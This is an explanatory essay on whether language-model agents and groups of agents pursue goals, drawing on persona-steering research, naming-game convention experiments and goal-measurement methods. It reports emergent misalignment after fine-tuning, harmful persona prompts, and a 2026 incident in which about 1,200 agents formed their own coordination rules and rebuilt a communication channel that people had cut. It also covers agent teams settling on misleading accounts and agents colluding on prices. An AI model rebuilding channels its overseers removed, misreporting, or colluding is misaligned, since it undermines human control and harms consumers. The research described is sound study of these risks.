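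A goal-directed system should correct drift. Suppose each action pushes an agent off course by a random amount, typically one unit. After 100 actions without correction, it will typically be about 10 units off. If it halves its deviation before each action, it will stay within about 1.2 units most of the time. Language-model agents cope with some disturbances. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent on a grid performed just as well after layout changes that left the task equally hard. However, irrelevant cues that looked like goals could mislead it.

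### How one adjustment can change a whole character

Researchers have found that they can often alter a model's character with a single change, even though so many components are involved.

A property can be spread over many parts and still be simple to describe. One number describes the temperature of a room, and every thermostat in the room responds to it, even though no single air molecule stores it. A language model's internal state is a list of numbers, and a "direction" is a fixed pattern of increases and decreases across that whole list. The state's position along a direction is the equivalent of the room's temperature.

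Suppose the list has 10,000 numbers, and each varies randomly by about 1. When the model plays a certain character, each number shifts by 0.05, some up and some down. Nobody could identify the character from one number, because the shift is a twentieth of the random variation. But if we reverse the signs of the numbers that should go down and average all 10,000, the random variation shrinks to about 0.01, a fifth of the shift, provided the numbers vary independently. Any later component that combines the numbers this way can detect the character reliably, and many components can do so at once.

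Researchers can read a direction in the same way, or use it for steering, which means adding the pattern to the list to change the model's behaviour. *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual steering methods all act on directions spread over many neurons. It instead tests changing one number in one layer.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the direction in a model's internal states that corresponds to its default character. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, and averaged each model's internal states for each role. In all three models, the roles differed most along a direction running from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to characters resembling the Assistant, such as consultants and reviewers. The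 researchers then defined the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's usual state and its average state when playing a role.

Steering along this axis changed how the models described themselves. When the researchers told Qwen it was an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. After they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

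Prompts that assigned a harmful character made the models give harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with at most 4.5% for the same kinds of question without such a prompt. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues set a minimum position on the axis:

new state = h + max(τ − h·v, 0) v

In the formula, *h* is the internal state, *v* is the axis scaled to length one, h·v is the state's position along the axis, and τ is the minimum position. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the formula adds 2. If the position is 7, it adds nothing. This is negative feedback in one direction only, like a thermostat that can heat but not cool. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without reducing performance on four tests of ability.

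A similar direction affects misbehaviour. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of insecure code or bad advice in one field. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. A version trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery to a user who needed money quickly.

Researchers at OpenAI compared GPT-4o's features before and after training it on bad advice. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, had become more active. It also responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it reduced misbehaviour in the altered versions. This suggests that the training had strengthened a kind of character the model could already represent.

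One direction doesn't capture everything about a character. Lu and colleagues needed between 4 and 19 directions to account for 70% of the differences between roles. The OpenAI team found ten features that strongly affected misbehaviour in different ways. The toxic persona feature increased recommendations of illegal acts but not factual errors, whereas a feature related to sarcasm did increase factual errors.

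A direction that changes behaviour doesn't have to be a central controller either. Harvester ants forage more when researchers give them dopamine, but the dopamine doesn't contain a plan for foraging. Similarly, many components respond to a model's position on the Assistant Axis, and that position depends on the text. Lu and colleagues found that the position depended most on the user's latest message. The models stayed close to the Assistant when they helped with code or writing, and drifted away from it in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI.

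### Whether one agent stands behind the characters

Marks and colleagues describe two opposing views of whether a language model has goals of its own behind the characters it plays, as an actor might want to be famous whatever the role. On one view, the model is like an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. On the other, it is more like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant but has no goals itself.

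Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this question in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks, and used the choices to score how much each model favoured each task. They then looked for a direction in the model's internal state that predicted these scores. For Gemma's usual Assistant character, the predictions correlated with the scores of new tasks at 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

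The same direction partly worked for other characters. When a prompt made Gemma play an evil character, its preferences correlated slightly negatively with the Assistant's (−0.15). The direction that the researchers had found with the Assistant still predicted the evil character's choices, with a correlation of 0.24. Harmless versions of tasks scored higher along this direction than harmful versions of the same tasks when Gemma played the Assistant, and lower when it played the evil character.

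The direction could also change what Gemma chose. Raising one task along it and lowering the other moved the chance that Gemma chose the raised task from about 5% to about 95%, on average across six characters. On open-ended questions, the same push made the evil character more evil.

The direction therefore seems to work as a common scale for characters with very different preferences. It represents how much the current character favours an option, and which options score high depends on the character. A safety tool that treats a high value as a sign of good intentions could fail badly if the character changes.

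Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences that stayed the same across characters and found no clear sign of any. This is evidence against a single agent with its own preferences behind all the characters, but it isn't decisive, because they tested only a small set of characters and used choices between ordinary tasks, which an underlying aim might not affect.

The Assistant has a special place among the characters. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that models trained to play the Assistant can recognise their own writing, while models without this training can't. It argues that if a model trained this way has a self, that self is the Assistant. But other characters can influence the Assistant. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that when models were trained on third-person stories about people, some of the people's traits carried over to the Assistant. *The Assistant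 Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) indicates that the Assistant also differs slightly between languages, so tests of its aims in English may not be a reliable guide to what it does in another language.

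## How groups of language-model agents come to act together

A language-model agent is a language model that takes a series of actions, often with tools, to carry out a task. In many systems with several agents, one agent acts as a central controller by dividing up the task and assigning the parts. Researchers have also built groups in which no agent directs the others, to see whether the agents still come to act together.

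Unlike ants and bees, language-model agents have learned from a vast amount of human writing. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) notes that they inherit strong social habits from this training. So if a group of agents behaves like a group of people, the agents may have learned the behaviour in training rather than developed it by interacting.

### Agreeing on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game, which researchers had already used to study how people settle on shared words. At each step, two random agents each chose a letter from the same list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. An agent's prompt included the choices and points from its last five games. It didn't mention a larger group, and agents earned no extra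 points if the whole group agreed.

The groups still converged on a single letter. Several letters were about equally common at first, and then one quickly took over. With three of the four models tested, this took no more than 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents reached agreement at a similar speed.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that conventions formed with ten of twelve models, so the result doesn't depend on the four that Ashery and colleagues used. But the paper also warns against using such groups as stand-ins for people. In one game, each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. Human players usually pay in less as the game goes on, but pay in more if they can punish those who give little. The agents' payments didn't decline, and with four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, punishment made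 the agents pay in less.

### A bias that appears after two games

Groups adopted some letters as conventions more often than others, even though all the letters were equally good. Sometimes this was due to individual agents' preferences. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, groups always settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly preferred it from the start.

In other cases, agents showed no initial preference. When agents running on Llama 3.1 70B could choose only Q or M, they chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game and 48.7% in their second, both close enough to half to be chance. In their third game, this rose to 56.3%.

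The difference comes from how agents react to their past games. Consider two agents that have each failed twice. The first played Q and then M, while its partners played M and then Q. The second had the same history with the letters reversed. The first then chose Q 45% of the time, while the second chose M 85% of the time. These rates would be equal if agents treated the letters alike. Together, two such agents choose M 1.4 times and Q 0.6 times on average. Other agents then meet M more often, which makes them more likely to adopt it.

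Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that is hard to find by studying agents in isolation. This is true if the test only asks an agent for its first choice. But the researchers also gave a single agent different histories and measured its reactions, so a tester who tried enough histories could find the bias without running a group. However, the number of possible histories grows quickly. When two players each choose between two letters, one game has four possible outcomes, and five games have 1,024 possible histories.

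### How few agents can overturn a convention

Each group kept its convention once it had one. The researchers then added agents that always chose the other letter. The whole group switched to that letter if there were enough of these committed agents, and otherwise stayed in a mixed state.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 2% in one case, a single agent in a group of 48, and 67% in another. The 2% result came from agents that remembered only three games, which may have made their old convention easier to dislodge. A letter that groups tended to favour was harder to overturn than one they didn't, and groups of Llama 3.1 agents that started out agreeing on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. Similar experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%, which is therefore a poor guide to how easily someone could manipulate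 a group of AI agents.

Each agent in the naming game has the goal of earning points. Whether the group also has a goal depends on which outcome we consider. A group will switch from M to Q, so neither letter is its goal. Agreement is a better candidate, because groups reach it from many starting points and can reach it again on a new letter after committed agents have broken the old convention. But each agent responds only to its own recent games, not to how far the whole group is from agreement, much as each thermostat in the hall responds only to its own setting. The group regulates agreement to some extent without representing it, and it fails to restore agreement when a few committed agents refuse to switch.

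### Agreement without a reward

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested ten models in groups of up to 1,000 agents without awarding points. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Half the agents started with one meaningless option and half with the other. One at a time, agents received a list of what all the others had chosen, then chose again. They had no memory of earlier choices, no reason to prefer either option, and no instruction to follow the majority.

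Let *m* be the majority's lead as a share of the group, so that *m* is 0 when the group is evenly split and 1 when everyone has chosen the first option. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chooses the first option was close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The researchers call β the majority force, and it measures how strongly the agent tends to follow the majority. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random.

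Suppose that 30 of 50 agents have chosen the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 0.5, the next agent chooses the first option with 55% probability, which is less than the option's current 60% share, so the lead tends to shrink. If β is 3, the probability is 77%, and the lead tends to grow. The turning point is β = 1. The exponent in the formula for Argentine ants similarly determines whether the leading branch gains or loses traffic.

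Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to line up with the majority. A low temperature in the magnet model corresponds to a high β. This let De Marzo and colleagues use results about magnets to work out when a group of agents would agree.

### Why large groups fail to agree

When β is above 1, a majority forms, but the group is not necessarily unanimous. At β = 1.5, for example, the majority settles at around 93%, because agents occasionally choose the other option, which balances their tendency to follow the majority.

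Full agreement gets harder as the group grows. When all the others agree, an agent still picks the other option with probability 1 / (1 + e^(2β)), which is 1.8% if β is 2. If every agent chooses once, a group of 50 will have about one dissenter on average, and often none. A group of 1,000 will have 18 on average and will practically never agree fully. To keep the average at about one dissenter, β has to be roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

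With most models, β also fell as the group grew. Miscounting doesn't seem to explain this, because the models did about as well on simple counting tasks with long lists as with short ones. Together, the two effects limit how large a group of each model can be and still agree in a reasonable time. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000.

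In one simulation, 150 Llama agents failed to agree in the time allowed. The researchers split them into groups according to their choices and ran the simulation again on each group, repeating this until the groups were small enough to agree.

Models that scored higher on a general test of knowledge and reasoning could usually agree in larger groups. All ten models date from 2023 or 2024, so current models may well have higher limits. The study compares these limits with the 150 to 300 people that some researchers consider the largest stable informal human group. Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, rightly urges caution about this comparison, since people coordinate through relationships, language and institutions, while the agents only saw a list of choices. The list also gave each agent information about the entire group, which no ant or bee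 has, so the agents were not acting on local information even though they had no central controller.

De Marzo told Öz that agents who are each well aligned can end up in "stable, collectively misaligned states purely through conformity". The experiment shows how conformity could do this, but the options were meaningless letters. When the researchers named the options "yes" and "no", the models preferred "yes" so strongly that the rule no longer fitted, and agents didn't reliably follow even a unanimous group. A strong preference for the right option might therefore protect a group from conforming to the wrong one.

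These groups settled into a pattern but did not pursue a goal. The agents received no reward, and none could do better or worse. If someone changed a few agents' choices, the others would bring them back to the pattern, but this isn't evidence of a goal, because a magnet and a ball in a bowl also recover from small disturbances.

Agents left to themselves don't always become more alike. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), 50 agents with different personalities could message one another freely and keep notes. Over 65 simulated hours, most of their contact narrowed to lasting pairs. This too is a pattern rather than the pursuit of a goal, unless agents who lose a partner turn out to look for another.

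### Information that no single agent has

It is easy to see when a group has agreed on a letter, but harder to tell whether agents that make different choices are coordinating or just working side by side. To detect coordination, Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for information about the group's future that is present in the group as a whole but not in any single member.

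Suppose two people each draw a card that is equally likely to be red or black, and they win a prize if the colours match. One card alone gives no information about whether they will win, but the two cards together give one bit, which is enough to know for certain. Riedl calls this kind of information synergy. Its opposite is redundancy, in which several members of a group carry the same information.

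One of Riedl's tests for synergy uses the score

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σₖ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the state of the whole group at time *t*, Xₖ,ₜ is the state of agent *k*, and I(A; B) is the number of bits that A provides about B. If the group's present state provides one bit about its next state and no single agent's state provides any, the score is 1. If each of ten agents carries that same bit, the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A positive score is evidence of synergy, but a negative score doesn't rule it out, because the score subtracts redundant information once for each agent that carries it.

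Riedl applied the tests to a guessing game. Each of ten agents names a whole number, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, and they don't know what the others guessed or how many others there are.

The game is difficult because agents that all make the same guess can't win it. Suppose the target is 234. If all ten agents guess 23, their total of 230 is too low. If they all go up to 24, their total of 240 is too high. They can swing between the two forever, like the machine that oversteers as it follows a moving light. They would win if four guessed 24 and six guessed 23, but they can't discuss who should guess which.

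### What changed when agents considered the others

Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also had a persona with a name, occupation, personality traits and values. In the third, the agents had personas and were told to think about what the other agents might do.

The synergy scores were typically above zero in all three conditions after Riedl corrected for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate them. But the evidence for any particular group was weak. Only about 3.5% of the groups passed the usual test of statistical significance, fewer than the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the case for synergy depends on pooling the groups. Riedl acknowledges that this kind of information is difficult to measure in short games.

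The conditions differed more clearly in how well three agents' guesses predicted the group's next error. The guesses predicted almost nothing in the first two conditions, but did significantly better than chance in the third. However, the guesses of the best two of the three agents predicted the error about as well as all three together. So the instruction seems mainly to have helped the agents respond consistently to the shared feedback, with little sign that it created complex information spread over many agents.

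Personas made the agents differ more consistently, and telling them to consider others increased these differences. One agent cited its experience corralling cattle as its reason for starting near the middle. Small differences like this are useful in the guessing game because they keep the agents from all moving together.

Yet GPT-4.1 groups were about equally successful in all three conditions. Groups did better when they had both more synergy and more redundancy, which suggests that agents need to contribute different things while aiming at the same target. Three other models (Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3) succeeded more often with personas and with the added instruction. The small Llama 3.1 8B mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Considering other agents can also backfire, since some Qwen3 agents got stuck in endless reasoning trying to reconcile their own strategy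 with the feedback.

These groups pursued a goal, because they used the error in their total to correct it. But the goal came from the instructions given to every agent, not from their interaction, and the game's program added up the guesses and sent all the agents the error. An ant colony has no equivalent of this program. Riedl also points out that simple systems, such as models of how a disease or rumour spreads, can show synergy, so a high synergy score doesn't show that a group has a goal.

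### Roles that nobody assigned

Agents can also affect one another through a lasting shared world. Subhadeep Pal, Fiona Wang and Markus Buehler introduced such a world, SwarmWorld, in August 2026. According to Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026), hundreds of identical agents move through it, gather materials, build devices and program them. At the end, the researchers remove the agents and expose the devices to disturbances the agents had not encountered.

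Some agents came to explore while others built, maintained what existed, or coordinated, though nobody had assigned them these roles. Agents also changed roles as the society's stock of technology matured. Most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing device, not when another agent told it about one. This is stigmergy, but the traces hold more information than a scent trail because an agent can read the program inside a device and run it again.

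Downes (2026), in *SwarmWorld*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that the experiments support "a bounded form of swarm advantage". Societies of agents that shared a world built a wider and more resilient range of technologies than agents working in isolation. But when the aim was a single outstanding device, the best of many isolated attempts was about as good.

Whether agents benefit from sharing their work depends on the objective, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a device needs three inventions and each agent has a 10% chance of making each one. An isolated agent has a 0.1% chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 200 isolated agents succeeds is only 18%. If the 200 can use one another's inventions, they are almost certain to have all three. Now suppose a different device needs one brilliant idea, which each agent has a 1% chance of finding. If all 200 search independently,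 the chance that at least one finds it is 87%. If most copy an early design and only 50 try something new, the chance falls to about 40%.

In TerraLingua, a simulated world from Cognizant, agents have limited lifespans and resources, but what they make outlasts them. They developed a division of labour without being assigned roles, along with cooperative norms and attempts at government.

The pattern of roles in SwarmWorld is only weak evidence of a shared goal. The final disturbances tested the devices after the agents had gone, so they show that the technology was robust but not that the society was. To test the society, researchers could remove all the builders and see whether other agents took up building, as harvester ants replace lost foragers. If they did, it would be reasonable to say that the society had the goal of maintaining its technology. Roles changed as the technology matured,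 which suggests that other agents might replace the builders.

### Swarm or tribe

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had intended to work separately formed a group with its own coordination rules. News reports called them a swarm. Morris (2026) argues in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* that they were a tribe, which he considers a more powerful form of collective intelligence than a swarm.

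Morris uses "swarm" to mean a group in which each member reacts to its neighbours, like ants on a scent trail or birds in a flock. A swarm is hard to stop because it has no leader, but a few compromised members can lead all the others astray. A tribe shares a pool of knowledge. Morris describes three instincts that made this possible in humans. People copy their peers, which creates norms. They imitate members with prestige, which creates ideals that some people will make sacrifices for. And they preserve the ways of the past, which creates institutions that outlast their founders. Together, these instincts allow knowledge to build up over generations.

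Morris sees all three in the July incident. The agents had rules that let them act as a unit, some gave up their own resources for the benefit of others, and they made arrangements for the group to continue. He finds it especially striking that these behaviours emerged spontaneously and in the same order as they did in human evolution.

There are reasons to doubt that last claim. In September 2026, the computer scientist Newport added a correction to his article *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, noting that the model involved had reportedly been trained in a way that favoured cooperation. Agents that have learned to cooperate and have read about human groups do not start from the same point as early humans. Newport also objects to explaining the incident by the agents' written reasoning, which is an imperfect record and can echo science fiction from the training data. This objection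 weakens Morris's evidence about why agents made sacrifices more than his evidence that they followed common rules, because anyone can check the latter against what the agents did.

The line between swarms and tribes is also less sharp than Morris suggests. He treats the danger from a few compromised members as a weakness of swarms, but a convention is a norm, and in the naming game a single committed agent could sometimes overturn one. Swarms can also preserve the past. An ant trail can outlast the ants that laid it, and agents in SwarmWorld inherit working programs from others without any known loyalty to the group. A better way to tell swarms from tribes might be to replace a group's members one by one and see whether the newcomers follow its rules even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

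This group is the best example here of agents pursuing a goal together without a controller. The Substack essay *AI: the swarm is here*, by baronca, points out that the agents divided up work and adapted their coordination when people intervened. This is what we would look for after blocking a system's usual route. The essay also argues that the agents had not adopted a goal of their own. According to OpenAI, they were still trying to do well on their assigned task, by means nobody had intended.

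## Whether it helps to attribute goals to distributed AI systems

According to baronca, after people removed the channel that the July 2026 agents were using to communicate, the agents built another. Anyone who thought of the group as pursuing its assigned task could have predicted this. Newport describes each agent's software as a loop in which a program sends a language model a prompt asking what to do next, carries out the answer, and describes the result in the next prompt. It would have been harder to predict the new channel from this description, which fits any such agent, whether or not it rebuilds a lost channel.

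Attributing a goal to a distributed AI system is useful if it lets us predict what the system will do in new conditions more accurately, or with less effort, than a description of the parts would. The conditions have to be new because we can always invent a goal that fits what has already happened. Effort matters because there can be too many parts to study. Rao reports in *walter mitty effects in ai incident* that the July agents left more than 70,000 messages and files.

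Sometimes the description of the parts is better on both counts. Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, recalls two Amazon booksellers whose programs set prices by tracking each other. In 2011, a biologist found an out-of-print textbook listed for $23,698,655.93 as a result. If one program charged 25% more than its rival and the other charged 1% less, each round would multiply the price by 1.25 × 0.99, or about 1.24, and a $50 book would pass $20 million after 61 rounds. Nothing in this system was aiming at $20 million. We can predict the whole rise from the two multipliers, and also that it would stop if the first program charged only 1% more than its rival.

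### Changing what an action does

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

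The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left 10%. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it chooses left, the chance is 30%.

If an experimenter changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap. A mouse that wants cheese and has time to learn about the ice will start choosing left, although the cheese is still usually on the right. A mouse with a fixed habit of choosing right will keep choosing right.

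A second change can distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter gives the mouse cheese wherever it ends up, a mouse that wants cheese will stop responding to changes in the ice, because its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese.

A thermostat fails this test because, if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, it would still switch the heater on when the room was cold. The thermostat together with its design process passes, since the designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because training adapts to the effects of actions but the finished system usually doesn't. Language-model agents are a less clear case. Their weights stay fixed after training, but they can often change their plans when the prompt describes a change in the world.

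The method also sorts decisions into agents, according to which final outcomes they respond to. Two programs that respond to one shared score count as a single agent, while two that each respond to their own score count as separate agents. In the naming game, the two players always won or lost points together, so a researcher would find one agent or two depending on whether they recorded the points as one score or two. To test which was right, they could stop awarding points to one of the players. If that player stopped trying to match, there were two agents whose interests had happened to coincide.

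Such experiments are much easier in a simulation than in the world, because the experimenter has to change how actions work and give the system a chance to learn of the change. Kenton and colleagues' proof that the method gives the right answer also assumes that every agent always makes the best available choice, which language models don't.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a number. They ask how much better we can predict a system's actions if we assume that it is pursuing a certain goal than if we guess at random. For a single decision, the score is

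score = max over β of the average of [ln p_β(action) − ln(1/N)]

Here *N* is the number of possible actions, and p_β(action) is the probability, predicted from the goal, of the action the system took. This probability is proportional to e^(βu), where *u* is how well the action is expected to serve the goal. β describes how reliably the system pursues the goal. When β is zero, the system acts at random, and when β is very high, it always takes the best action. The researchers use whichever β best predicts the system's actions, so a system that pursues its goal unreliably can still receive a positive score. The score is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

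A mouse that can tell where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time scores 0.19 nats, because predictions based on the goal of getting cheese have an average log probability of −0.50 and random guesses have −0.69. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and so does one that always goes away from it, because β can be negative. The measure therefore detects that behaviour depends on the cheese, but we need the sign of β to tell whether the mouse is seeking or avoiding it.

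An easy goal earns a lower score than a difficult one. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a grid where a simulated agent has to reach a target beside a cliff while the wind sometimes blows it off course. When they enlarged the target from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell, because more ways of moving would also have succeeded. The agent still scored highly for the narrower goal of reaching the nearest squares of the target.

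A made-up example shows how the measure could apply to a group. Two agents each choose left or right. Each goes left half the time, but their choices match 90% of the time. They therefore both go left in 45% of rounds, both go right in 45%, and split in each of the two possible ways in 5%. If we treat the pair's choice as one decision with four options, the goal "match" scores

0.9 × ln 0.45 + 0.1 × ln 0.05 − ln 0.25 = −1.02 + 1.39 = 0.37 nats

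Neither agent favours left or right, so each one's choices look like coin tosses when studied separately, and the goals "go left" and "go right" both score zero. For the pair, the goal "match" scores a total of 3.7 nats over ten rounds, which means that it typically makes the record about 40 times as probable as chance does.

This is not yet evidence that the pair has a goal neither member has. Suppose the first agent chooses at random, and the second sees its choice and copies it 90% of the time. If we take into account what the second agent saw, that agent scores 0.37 nats by itself. Describing them as one random agent and one copier then predicts the record exactly as well as describing them as a pair that tries to match. The agents might also match because they run on the same model and received the same prompt.

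We can separate these explanations by hiding the first agent's choice from the second. If matches fall to 50%, the description of the parts as copying was right. If the pair soon matches again by some other method, such as always going left, that description was wrong, and we could have predicted the new behavior by attributing a goal to the pair. We could also follow Kenton and colleagues' approach by rewarding the agents for choosing differently. If they know about the new reward and still match 90% of the time, matching was probably a side effect of their similarity.

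Riedl used shuffled data to deal with a similar problem in the guessing game. Shifting each agent's guesses in time preserves its habits but breaks its coordination with the others. Mixing up which agent made which guess breaks any stable roles. If a group's score drops after one of these changes but not the other, we learn where the coordination came from.

### Testing what a language model is willing to do

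A system may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes these two causes. The researchers tested models on the subtasks of a larger task to find out what each model could do, then measured how fully the model used those abilities in the whole task. The tasks required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. For instance, a model trying to estimate something accurately should take many measurements.

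Suppose a task has two steps. Model A can do the first step 90% of the time and the second 80% of the time, so it should complete the task about 72% of the time if it makes full use of its abilities. Model B can do the first step 90% of the time and the second 40% of the time, so it should complete the task about 36% of the time. If both models succeed 36% of the time, they get the same score on an ordinary test, but only Model B is making full use of its abilities.

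A shortfall is harder to interpret in a group. Ten agents may each be able and willing to do their part and still fail because they can't work out who should do what, as often happened in the guessing game. To extend the method to groups, researchers would have to measure coordination as a separate ability.

MacDermott and colleagues point out that a score based on behaviour holds only for the conditions in which it was measured. They suggest that examining a system's internal workings could give more reliable results. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* combines both kinds of evidence by testing an agent's behaviour, including on tasks with several goals, and probing its internal states. A group of agents has no single internal state to probe. The nearest equivalent is a shared record, such as a message board, but agents may leave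 out things that affect what they do.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

*Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) showed that we can't infer what a system wants from its behaviour without making assumptions about how it chooses. A pair of agents that matches 90% of the time may be trying to match and sometimes failing, trying to differ and usually failing, or behaving that way without any goal. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, because the strange explanations can be as simple as the sensible one.

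This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know a system's true goal, but less serious for prediction. If two goals lead to the same behaviour in every condition we care about, we don't have to choose between them. Otherwise, we can look for a condition in which they would lead to different behaviour. For example, raising the reward for matching should make agents that want the reward match more often.

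We also have to restrict which goals we consider, because any system that behaves consistently is perfectly directed towards the goal of doing exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore measure goals about the state of the world, such as where the cheese ends up, and leave out goals about the system's own actions. For the same reason, they say it would not be very insightful to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes.

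But the choice of what to measure affects the result. MacDermott and colleagues accept that a system can get a misleadingly low score if nobody thinks to measure the outcome it is pursuing. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. That may be true of a single overall score. But if two observers each write down the goal they attribute to a system and how they expect it to behave in a new experiment, the experiment can show that one of them was wrong.

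It can be particularly hard to tell a goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system can affect an outcome only through an intermediate step, it will score at least as highly for the step as for the outcome. The advantage is that evidence of a goal for next week has to show up in what the system tries to bring about tomorrow. The drawback is that if the July agents could do well on their task only by communicating, they would have scored at least as highly for keeping a channel open as for the task.

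The difference would matter to anyone who wanted to stop such a group, because agents that rebuild the channel only to finish a task should stop when the task ends, but they may continue if having the channel has become a goal in itself. An experimenter could test this by giving each agent a way to finish the task alone, then removing the channel again to see whether they rebuild it.

### When the goal changes before anyone has inferred it

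Inferring a goal takes time. In the matching example, each round provides 0.37 nats of evidence, so it takes about 13 rounds before "match" predicts the record 100 times better than chance. If the pair changes its goal every ten rounds, an observer will never collect that much evidence for one goal before it changes.

*When Models Identify as a Swarm*, a forum post about the July incident, summarises research by Douglas and colleagues on what language models take themselves to be. A model can identify with its weights (the strengths of its connections), with one running copy, with a character, or with a whole family of models. This identity affects how the model behaves, and it can change during a conversation about something else if the user holds a particular view of what language models are. The post suggests that a sense of belonging to a swarm could have spread among the July agents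 through their message board. If so, an agent's aims might have depended on which messages it had just read.

One remedy is to watch many agents at once. A hundred independent pairs would provide 37 nats of evidence in a single round. But copies of one model that read the same message board are far from independent, so together they may provide little more evidence than one pair.

It may work better to look for a goal that changes more slowly. In the naming game, the goal of agreeing on a letter lasts longer than the preference for any particular letter. We can also try to predict how goals change, as we can predict where the temperature will settle in the hall with three thermostats by using its formula. If researchers knew how reading certain messages shifts an agent's aims, they could predict new aims without inferring each one from scratch. But when a model's errors are mostly inconsistent,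 we can't predict them well from any goal, however quickly we infer it.

### Local incentives behind a group goal

A group can reliably produce a result that none of its members is aiming at. The blog post *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* describes an experiment in which a team of agents with different roles dealt with a problem. Each agent summarised the cause to suit its own role, and later agents inherited the summary. The team ended up with a misleading account and did not correct it when better information arrived. Pressure from leaders made little difference.

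Unlike the team, a single agent that went through the same scenario did not drift into a false account. This doesn't prove that teamwork was the problem, because a single agent also has no need to rely on other agents' summaries. Either explanation points to how information passed between the agents, and the author suggests having one agent keep track of the facts for everyone. An observer who saw only the result might miss this, say that the team wanted to hide the truth, and try to train the agents to be more honest. Small local goals seem to explain the team's behavior better than one goal at the top, as Segel thought they did for the immune system.

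Prices are a harder case. Baronchelli cites a simulation by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language-model agents. Treating the sellers as a group that is trying to keep prices high might predict these markets' behavior quite well. But Fish and colleagues also found that small, harmless-looking changes to the wording of the agents' instructions affected how far prices rose. Nobody would predict this effect from the group goal, and a regulator who wanted to bring prices down would need to know about it.

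### What makes a group an agent

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit set a higher standard than successful prediction. As List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, explains, an agent has to meet three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which play the role of beliefs.
- It has states that represent how it would like things to be, which play the role of desires or goals.
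- It can act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

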